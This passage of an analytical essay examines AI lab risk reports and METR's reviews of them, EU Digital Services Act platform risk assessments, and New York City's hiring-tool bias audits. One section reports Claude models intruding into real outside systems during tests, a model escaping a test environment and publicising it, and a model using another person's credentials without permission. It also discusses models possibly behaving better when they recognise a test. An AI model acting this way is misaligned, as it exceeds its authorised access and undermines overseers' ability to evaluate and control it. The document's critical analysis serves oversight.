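The other part of METR's argument for low risk has the same character. In a separate review of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer or users, METR (2026) also agreed with "very low", partly because weeks of use had passed without a major incident. Suppose that the model had been in use for eight weeks. A weekly chance of disaster $q$ would be hard to reconcile with the quiet period only if

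$$(1-q)^8 < 0.05$$

which means a $q$ above about 31%. Eight quiet weeks alone can rule out a model that causes disasters all the time, but not one that causes a disaster every few years. They are more informative about small failures, because a model with a strong tendency to sabotage would probably show it somewhere in millions of conversations.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument into numbered claims, which makes it much easier to criticise than a single adjective would be. The claims still express likelihood in words rather than numbers. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

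How much these add up to depends on how far they overlap. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and that each figure is what someone would conclude from that evidence alone after starting at 50%. If the four are independent, the combined odds are

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.018$$

or a probability of about 1.8%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the models do not behave better when they recognise a test, the answer could stay close to 20%. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, writing that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A regulator would want to know whether "very unlikely" was nearer to 2% or to 20%.

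On 20 October, METR published a review of this part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

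Their reason for agreeing matters as much as their agreement, because if a model is safe only because it is weak, its more capable successor may not be safe. The rating of "low" therefore needs an expiry date. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is hard to set confident limits on loss-of-control risk even for the next few months. If that is right, a reader in December can learn little from a rating of the July models about the models then in use inside the company.

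A second dispute is over whether Anthropic's models have already crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. METR had much better access for this review than for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't easily decide who is right. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible readings anyway.

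Anthropic also revised its threshold definitions for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between the February and August reports. It had already issued five versions of the policy between September 2023 and February 2026, about one every seven months. Several more could appear before Karnofsky's two-year forecast comes due in 2028. To grade the forecast then, someone will have to run tests for a definition that Anthropic no longer uses.

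The August report also disclosed a failure in a safeguard, the automatic filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Karnofsky had praised the written report on these safeguards because staff who wanted to weaken them knew they would have to explain the change in the next edition. Having to explain changes works as a check on what people propose, but it didn't catch a gap that had been there from the first day. A risk assessment that assumed full coverage would have understated the risk for eleven months.

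### The intrusions of summer 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

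Earlier documents had described most of the elements of what followed. OpenAI had warned about hacking ability in December 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 described the model using another person's credentials, without asking, to finish a task. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that an early version had broken out of a test environment when told to try and then, without being told to, publicised how it had escaped. The companies also knew they depended on isolated test environments, which is why OpenAI described its own in May.

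Someone who put these together could have made a forecast in the spring, such as a 20% chance that one of the company's models would gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation during a test by the end of September. Because the event happened, this forecast would have earned a poor Brier score of 0.64. But a 20% risk is high enough that somebody would probably have checked the network settings.

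Anthropic's February rating addressed a different question, the risk of sabotage, and relied partly on the argument that the models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own. The later incidents don't contradict this. Anthropic examined them in September and judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A model can therefore pass an assessment for hidden schemes and still do serious damage because it is too determined to finish its task.

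The rating also covered only contributions to a catastrophe, and nobody has called the intrusions a catastrophe. "Very low" is therefore as defensible after the summer as it was before, even though the intrusions would have surprised most people who read the rating in February. A rating limited to catastrophes will hardly ever turn out wrong, which is another reason to forecast smaller failures too.

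Whether the incidents count against a forecast about misalignment also depends on who describes them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. If so, they did not test the forecast. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. Both descriptions are partly true, since the models needed both an open connection and the disposition to use it. A forecaster who can choose between them after the event can defend almost any prediction.

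By August, Anthropic had renamed the subject of its assessment from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It now argues separately about the harm from misalignment it already knows about, and the measures it examines include isolating test environments. Readers of the next report will be able to compare that part of the assessment with what has happened since.

The intrusions also show that the documentation scores would make poor forecasts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had the four highest grades for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute index, which stopped collecting evidence eight weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure. All four have since disclosed or confirmed intrusions. These companies have some of the most capable models, test them hard for hacking ability, and told the public when something went wrong. A company that runs no such tests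 can't have a model escape from one. So the intrusions probably don't mean that careful assessment made the models more dangerous. But none of the index's six indicators for risk assessment measures how safely a company runs its tests.

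## Three rounds of platform risk assessments under the EU Digital Services Act

Large online platforms began sending risk assessments to the EU in 2023, two years before the AI Act placed a similar duty on AI developers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. Unlike in the AI Act, the term here means social harms listed in the DSA, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. Reviewers have compared three rounds of these assessments. Some of the harms have happened, so anyone can look up what a platform wrote beforehand.

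### The yearly cycle

The duty covers services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At the end of August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the number of companies under these rules to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The rules apply four months after a company receives notice, so OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT is due around the end of the year.

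In the Council of the EU's published text, Article 34 requires a company to assess its risks by the date the rules start to apply, at least once a year after that, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, gender-based violence, and harm to health, children and well-being. The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is. It must also examine how its recommendation algorithms, moderation and advertising affect the risks, whether people could deliberately manipulate the service, and how conditions differ between countries and languages.

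Article 35 requires safeguards that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Under Article 37, the company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. Under Article 42, the company sends the assessment to the Commission and its national regulator as soon as it is complete, but can wait until three months after receiving the audit report to publish the assessment.

The first 19 services wrote their first risk assessments in August and September 2023, but the European Commission takes the view that they only had to publish from 2024, the year of their first audit. DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* describes how, in November 2024, some companies released their 2023 edition, others released the 2024 one, and a few released both. X's third assessment covers the year from July 2024 and came out in late 2025, so readers may learn about a risk more than a year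 after it arose.

Companies must keep the documents supporting their risk assessments for at least three years. According to a recital of the *Digital Services Act*, this is meant to let later assessments build on earlier ones and show how the risks have evolved. The documents should be enough to check earlier assessments against what happened, but none of these four articles requires companies to do so.

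### From inherent risk to residual risk

Most platforms rate each risk twice, once before safeguards (inherent risk) and once after them (residual risk). X (2025) divides its risks into 13 assessments and rates the probability and severity of each. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can repair it. X combines probability and severity into an inherent risk score, then multiplies that by a score for its safeguards, which it calls controls, to get the residual risk.

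| Risk on X, 2025 | Inherent risk | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |
| Copyright and similar infringement | Low | Defined | Low |

This method uses probability only at the start, where it adds little information. X called the spread of illegal hate speech "almost certain" because it had suspended accounts and removed posts for hate speech in the past year. Some hate speech will always appear on a platform with 94 million monthly users in the EU, so the rating would be the same every year. X also wrote that copyright infringement was likely to occur regularly, but rated its probability as only "possible".

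A useful forecast would quantify the risk both before and after safeguards. Suppose a platform expects its users to upload a million illegal posts next year. Safeguards that stop 90% would leave 100,000, while those that stop 99% would leave 10,000. The platform could call the risk "managed" in either case. It could instead forecast a 20% chance that more than 50,000 illegal posts will each stay online for over a day, then check its own records a year later to see whether that happened.

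X's estimates of reach are also weak for some harms. X rated the reach of child sexual abuse material as only moderate because users reported it less often than other violations, but people who seek out such material have little reason to report it. X admits that user reports are an imperfect measure.

Other platforms use different scales, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Ann-Kathrin Watolla of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society reviewed the first two rounds of reports from social media companies. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) reports that Snapchat rated probability on three levels; LinkedIn, TikTok and X used four; and Google used no scale. The most serious tier is 5 on Meta's scale but 1 on X's.

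In Facebook's 2024 report, Meta rated the inherent risk of child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and copyright infringement at tier 2. After accounting for safeguards, it rated all three at tier 2, so the final ratings did not discriminate between them. Meta may have intended this, since a company that puts most of its effort into its worst risks will tend to even them out.

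### What reviewers found

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, published *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* in March 2026. ECNL read the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on fundamental rights. It found that the later reports were better structured and easier to read, and that all the platforms except YouTube now have a separate section on fundamental rights. But it saw no meaningful improvement in content, even though each report runs to more than 100 pages.

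TikTok, for example, rated the residual risk to fundamental rights "Medium in Year 3". It listed the five rights it considered most relevant but did not explain how likely or severe the harm to each was. X explained its tiers but gave no criteria for assigning a risk to one. ECNL judged the platforms against its own recommendations, which go further than the Act in places, but these two criticisms don't depend on those recommendations, because a reader can't check a rating without knowing what would have produced a different one.

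ECNL also compared the assessments with figures the platforms had published elsewhere. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 of them, or 51%. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints, yet reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. Neither company seriously discussed these reversals in its risk assessment.

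The TikTok figures contradict each other less than they appear to, because people mostly appeal decisions they think were wrong, so appeals contain far more errors than decisions in general. Even a 2% error rate over 65 million decisions would produce 1.3 million errors. But TikTok could have explained this, and either company could have used its figures to make a forecast. YouTube, for example, could have predicted what share of appeals it would reverse in the next six months and checked the prediction against hundreds of thousands of cases.

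X used appeals differently, to estimate its accuracy at roughly 99%. It reported that users appealed about 2% of the posts it had given a "restricted reach" label, and that it reversed its decision in 1% of those appeals. By the same method, YouTube's accuracy would be 49%. A platform can score well on this measure by rejecting almost every appeal, whether or not the original decisions were right.

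Some of the text is boilerplate of the kind found in the risk sections of listed companies' filings. Facebook and Instagram list the same six ways that moderation can harm users, and the wording differs only in the platform's name. X's 2025 report repeats a paragraph from its 2024 report, quoted by Watolla, about "bad actors" who may stay a step ahead. The 2025 report is X's third, but on the fourth page X calls it "this second assessment", presumably because someone copied the sentence from the previous year's report. It also repeats word for word the overall conclusion of X (2024) that the platform's controls reduced most risks to a low or medium level.

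If a risk has not changed, a company has no reason to describe it differently, and rewriting old text just to make it look new wastes staff time. Repeating the text becomes a problem when the service has changed since it was written.

Two groups that work on democracy, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, looked only at elections and civic debate. Reich and Calabrese (2025) had analysed the first published reports for them. In February 2026 the groups followed this with *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), which covers the reports published in late 2025 by Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. It rates each company on four questions:

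- whether the company treats its own design as a source of risk
- how broadly it understands civic debate
- whether outsiders can judge its safeguards
- how open it is about its staffing and consultation

The scale runs from "very weak" to "very strong". Of the 20 ratings, 12 were "weak", seven were "limited" and one was "very weak". No company scored higher than "weak" on whether outsiders can judge its safeguards, because none published a baseline or estimated what would have happened without the safeguards. The groups concluded that the second set of reports showed little real progress. They had not used this scale for the first set, though, so the ratings don't measure change between the two sets.

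Both reviews come from organisations that want stricter enforcement, and both relied on the public versions of the reports. The Commission receives the full versions and could judge them more favourably, but where it has announced findings, it has mostly been critical too.

### The European Board's overviews

The European Board for Digital Services, where the national regulators meet, has to publish a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best ways to reduce them. The report would be a natural place to compare past assessments with events. The Board published the first one in November 2025, and Watolla argues that it mostly summarised what others had written. It followed the Act's list of risks in order, did not examine which risks were more common in which countries, and listed safeguards without assessing whether they worked.

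Watolla also accuses the Board of covering only harms that had already happened and leaving out foreseeable ones. The accusation is based on the Board's statement that its report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". That statement is unclear, and the Board may instead have meant that it was listing risks without claiming that any of them had happened. On either reading, the Board did not compare what platforms had foreseen with what happened.

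*From First to Second Iteration* also warns that if the Board sets no standard, platforms may conclude that tidying up their procedures each year is enough.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published the second report on 1 July, and it improves on the first in some respects. It draws on assessments and audits from 23 platforms and two search engines and groups safeguards by type of service, so a marketplace can see what other marketplaces do. The Board also reported that AI-generated sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, had spread widely on some platforms. But it again declined to call any practice "best" or even "good", and wrote that nothing in the report was guidance or a judgement on compliance. It expects to identify best practices in future editions, as experience builds up.

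This caution is sensible, because if the Board praised a company's safeguards, the company's lawyers would quote the praise in any later case. But the Board could publish an outcome check without judging whether anyone had broken the law. It would only need to list each risk that a platform had rated "low" and record whether a serious failure followed.

### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024 a far-right candidate, Călin Georgescu, unexpectedly led the first round of Romania's presidential election. On 6 December the constitutional court unanimously annulled the result, partly because Romanian intelligence services had found signs of Russian influence operations. Local civil society groups accused TikTok of amplifying content that favoured Georgescu.

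TikTok had foreseen this kind of harm. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, notes that TikTok made election misinformation a "Tier 1" priority in its 2023 assessment. According to EFF, a US digital rights group, TikTok's report had eight pages on risks to elections and civic debate. But ECNL found that the 2023 assessment included only two national case studies, on Spain and France, which would have been of little use to a team preparing for a vote in Romania.

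The dates of most national elections are public well in advance, so TikTok could have listed those due in the coming year and estimated the probability that a covert network would reach, say, a million users before each one. Most of the estimates would have been guesses, but TikTok would have had to decide whether Romania was more exposed than Lithuania, and whether it had enough Romanian-speaking moderators. X had this kind of gap too. ECNL points out that it had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

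The Commission came close to checking TikTok's risk assessments against outcomes when it opened formal proceedings on 17 December 2024. It announced in *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* that it would investigate whether TikTok had dealt properly with the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections. It had already studied TikTok's 2023 and 2024 assessments and some of the company's internal documents.

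But the Commission has been slow. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that the case was still open in January 2026. Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU needed rapid responses instead of findings after the fact.

TikTok did become more open. Its 2025 assessment describes at length how it tried to protect the Romanian elections. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, thinks this was very likely a defence against the accusations. Companies naturally write more about a subject once they are under investigation for it. Readers can still learn from TikTok's account, but it describes an election that had already gone wrong.

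### TikTok Lite

The duty to assess a feature before launch has produced a much quicker result. In April 2024 TikTok introduced the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Users could earn points for watching videos, liking content and inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that should have come before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline, and on 22 April the Commission opened proceedings. It suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards programme without properly assessing whether it would be addictive, especially for children, and threatened to suspend the programme.

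TikTok voluntarily suspended the rewards within days. In August it promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the promise legally binding. The case lasted less than four months.

The Commission could move fast because it only had to ask for a document, without proving that anyone had become addicted or that a forecast was wrong. This makes the pre-launch duty easy to enforce, but a company can also easily satisfy it with a bad assessment. If TikTok had filed a ten-page assessment in March that rated the risk of addiction "low", the Commission would have had to argue about its quality, and the rewards might have stayed available for far longer.

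### Grok's images on X

In its August 2025 assessment, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low residual risk and put it in the bottom tier. X acknowledged that new AI tools in general might make the problem worse, but wrote that no particular incident had changed the risk over the past year. It did not discuss Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users could call on within the platform. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk.

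A few months later, in late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it produced images of them undressed. According to Vergnolle, Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that users spread on X.

X's safeguards may have been adequate for the risk it had in mind. Several of them compare uploads with databases of known abuse images. A picture that Grok has just made isn't in any database, so those checks would miss it. If X had assessed Grok, its staff could have seen this gap without any special forecasting skill.

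In fairness to X, the report described its services at around 30 June 2025, before the scandal. This shows a weakness of the yearly assessments, which largely cover the past year. The Act relies on pre-launch assessments to catch new risks. X wrote in the same report that all products went through safety checks before release, and that it had a process for assessing features likely to have a critical impact. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into, among other things, whether X had done a pre-launch assessment of Grok's functions and submitted it before launch.

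The investigation was still open in early December. One issue is whether X could legally leave Grok out of its risk assessment. Vergnolle argues that it could not, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system, and the Act covers both. If a platform can decide which products to assess, it can leave the most dangerous one out of its forecasts and still rate the others accurately.

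The episode makes "low" look like a terrible forecast, but a single failure can't show that. Suppose that X had given each of its 13 risks a 5% chance of a serious failure in the following year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%$$

so one failure would be no great surprise. The way to test the word is to collect many ratings. If the 25 services in the Board's second report each rated 13 risks, and half of these came out "low", regulators would have about 160 "low" ratings a year. At 5% each, they should expect about eight serious failures. If 30 occurred, "low" would clearly be too optimistic. Platforms, unlike AI developers, already produce enough ratings for such a test. They would only have to attach numbers to them.

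### Meta's scam advertisements

Sometimes a platform correctly identifies a risk, but the risk persists. Meta had added its own category to its assessments for deceptive and misleading behaviour such as fraud. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements had produced billions of views in the EU. The risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports.

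The Commission also found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk was and, in particular, had paid too little attention to tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos in which a public figure seems to recommend an investment. A general warning about fraud was accurate in each of those years. If Meta had forecast the number of fake celebrity endorsements, comparing that forecast with the actual number after a year would have shown whether its safeguards were working.

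Meta can still respond, and the findings may change. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has made similar provisional findings against TikTok. In February 2026, it announced that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm its users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In November, it objected to the tendency of TikTok's main feed to lead people down "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

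These cases give companies a reason to take the assessments seriously, since a superficial one can now count against them. X already tries to limit how others may use its assessment, writing that the results "should not be used for other regulatory or litigation purposes".

### Auditors, redactions and American politics

The yearly audit should catch poor assessments before the Commission has to, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions on its risk assessment and its safeguards. X then changed auditor, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out most of the early audits, and the DSA Observatory describes FTI's critical report as a break from the norm those three firms were trying to establish. X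 may have had other reasons to switch, but its decision could still make auditors who want to keep their clients more reluctant to give negative opinions.

Platforms may remove material from the public version of a report if it is confidential, or if publishing it would weaken their security, endanger public security or harm users. Some of these redactions are hard to object to. X points out that people who trade in abuse images constantly probe its defences, and a precise description of its filters would help them. The case for redacting totals is much weaker. X also removed the number of accounts it had suspended for child sexual exploitation, which would be of little use to an offender but would help researchers compare one year with the next. In its guidance, the Commission says that redactions should be exceptional, and that companies should mark them visibly and justify each one.

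The Commission refused to release X's risk assessment. It argued that such reports were as sensitive as documents that EU courts allow it to keep secret in certain other procedures, but the European Ombudsman disagreed.

Politics may also affect the wording of the reports. Bernard compared the 2025 reports with the previous year's and found that several US companies had moved towards the language of the Trump administration, which regards the Act as a tool of censorship. In the parts Bernard read, Google replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information" and added "potentially" before "harmful" in several places. It also dropped the World Health Organization as an example of a reliable medical source. Meta changed "hate speech" to "hateful conduct" and called freedom of expression its "north star". LinkedIn no longer discussed its policy on health misinformation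 in the body of its report.

The timing fits a political explanation but does not prove one. Meta had relaxed its rules on hate speech in early 2025, so an accurate report had to change, and the new term in its report matched the one in its published rules. Bernard accepts that some omissions may have been for brevity, and that US officials are unlikely to read these documents. But Google and LinkedIn had also loosened their rules on speech about gender identity, and neither mentioned this in its assessment. Such a change could well affect the risk of hate speech, and a regulator would expect the assessment to include it.

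The pressure from Washington has since grown. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department asked in September 2026 to support X's court challenge to a €120 million fine under the Act. The fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, among other things, but not its risk assessments. Still, a US company that writes frankly about hate speech or election interference now has to consider how the text would look at home.

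TikTok, by contrast, added gender identity to its list of hate speech categories in 2025 and gave more detail about its fact-checking, although its US business depended on the same administration's goodwill.

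## Impact assessments and bias audits for automated decisions

Employers, lenders and public agencies use software to help decide whom to hire, who can borrow and who qualifies for benefits. The people affected rarely know how the software works, so some governments require the organisations using it to assess it. In the twenty jurisdictions that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers, such duties are more common than duties on companies that build general-purpose models.

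An organisation can defeat the purpose of a duty to anticipate AI harms by making no assessment, assessing the wrong thing, or predicting harm so vaguely that nobody can later tell whether the prediction was right. New York City's law on hiring software is useful for seeing the difference between these failures, because researchers have spent hundreds of hours looking for the documents that employers were supposed to publish.

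### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which took effect in July 2023, regulates "automated employment decision tools". An employer that uses such a tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects (the selection rate), then divides each rate by the highest rate to get the group's impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

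US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The audit also does not cover age or disability.

A bias audit usually describes people who have already applied, so it isn't strictly a forecast. But an employer that keeps using the tool is relying on it to treat next year's applicants in much the same way.

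### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different duties. If one gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, it needs an audit. If the other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, it doesn't. Applicants can't see the weights and have no formal way to challenge what the employer says about them.

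For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, most of them in the auditing business. Those who knew about the drafting said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. In public comments on the final rules, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups supported the test, and the city kept it.

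*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports the most systematic search for compliance, which took place in autumn 2023. Acting as job seekers, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the findings and emailing the employers, the researchers found bias audits for 18 employers and notices to candidates for 13, with only 11 employers having both. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about warehouses or restaurants.

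The students found no audit for more than 95% of these employers, but the study can't establish how many of them were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one that it considers exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit and be hiding it, or have posted it where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

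The number of employers that post audits doesn't show how many are breaking the law. In a hypothetical city, 5 of every 100 employers post an audit, which is about what the study found. If the law covers 20 of the 100, 15 are breaking it, but if it covers only the 5 that posted, none are. A job seeker would find the same websites in either case.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. But an employer that reaches this conclusion never has to find out whether its software is biased, and it leaves no record of its reasoning for a regulator to question.

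### Why an employer might hide an audit

A violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day, for a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues. But an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to every rejected applicant's lawyer and to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider it safer to break the city's law than to publish.

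There is some evidence that employers withhold unfavorable audits. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. In the audits still online, 377 of 386 impact ratios were 0.8 or higher, which is nearly 98% (the paper gives 96%, which doesn't match its own count). Yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.

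However, employers don't hide every bad result. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This sounds like a contradiction of the earlier figure, but it need not be, because each audit can contain many ratios. The 386 ratios in the first study came from 13 different reports, or about 30 each. If every ratio had the same small chance of falling below 0.8, and they were independent, the chance that a set of 30 would include at least one low ratio would be

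$$1-\left(1-\frac{9}{386}\right)^{30}\approx 51\%$$

Real ratios aren't independent, because one tool produces many of them. Even so, an employer can truthfully advertise that 98% of its ratios are fine while a critic points out that about half of all audits show a possible problem.

### The city checks, and the state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The Comptroller reviewed the two years to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective".

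The department had mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tried to make some through 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. (Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

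The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department hasn't agreed that all 17 are breaches. But differences of legal opinion are unlikely to explain so large a gap, especially as the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

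All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published a bias audit, so neither review could find a company that had ignored the law by publishing nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Without these steps, it will see little evidence of non-compliance even if the problem is widespread.

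This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner in early 2026. The department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how automated decision tools affect employees. The department or the people running the study could help most by asking a random sample of employers which tools they use and how much weight they give them, so that researchers can estimate how many audits should exist.

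### Auditing the wrong thing

An employer can follow the rules and still publish an audit that contains almost no information about its own hiring. The rules allow invented "test data" when there aren't enough real applicants, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used it. In some cases the auditor had given fake applicants scores from a random number generator, which will usually show no bias even if the real tool is biased.

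Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but it was often unclear whether they were the employer's own. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, and a reader usually can't tell how much came from each company. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of tools made by the vendor HireVue, appear to share some of the same results. The rules on pooling may permit this, but a Pfizer applicant would learn little from the audit about Pfizer's own hiring.

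The required measure can also miss bias in whom an employer selects. When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the rates are equal. But the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 15 of whom are men. The audit doesn't report the impact ratio for interviews, which is 5% divided by 15%, or 0.33.

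Missing data causes yet more trouble. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these outnumbered the applicants who had. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and another $x$ applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

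$$\frac{s}{n+x}\le \text{rate}\le\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. The published figure would be 0.8 in either case.

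When the researchers applied the method to real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Companies have still drawn strong conclusions from these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave passes even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it gave a fail.

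### Comparing one year with the next

The law requires an audit every year, so comparing each year's results with the next could have provided a simple check on outcomes. If an employer reports a ratio of 0.9 in 2023 and 0.7 in 2024, the 2023 ratio was a poor guide to how the tool would behave.

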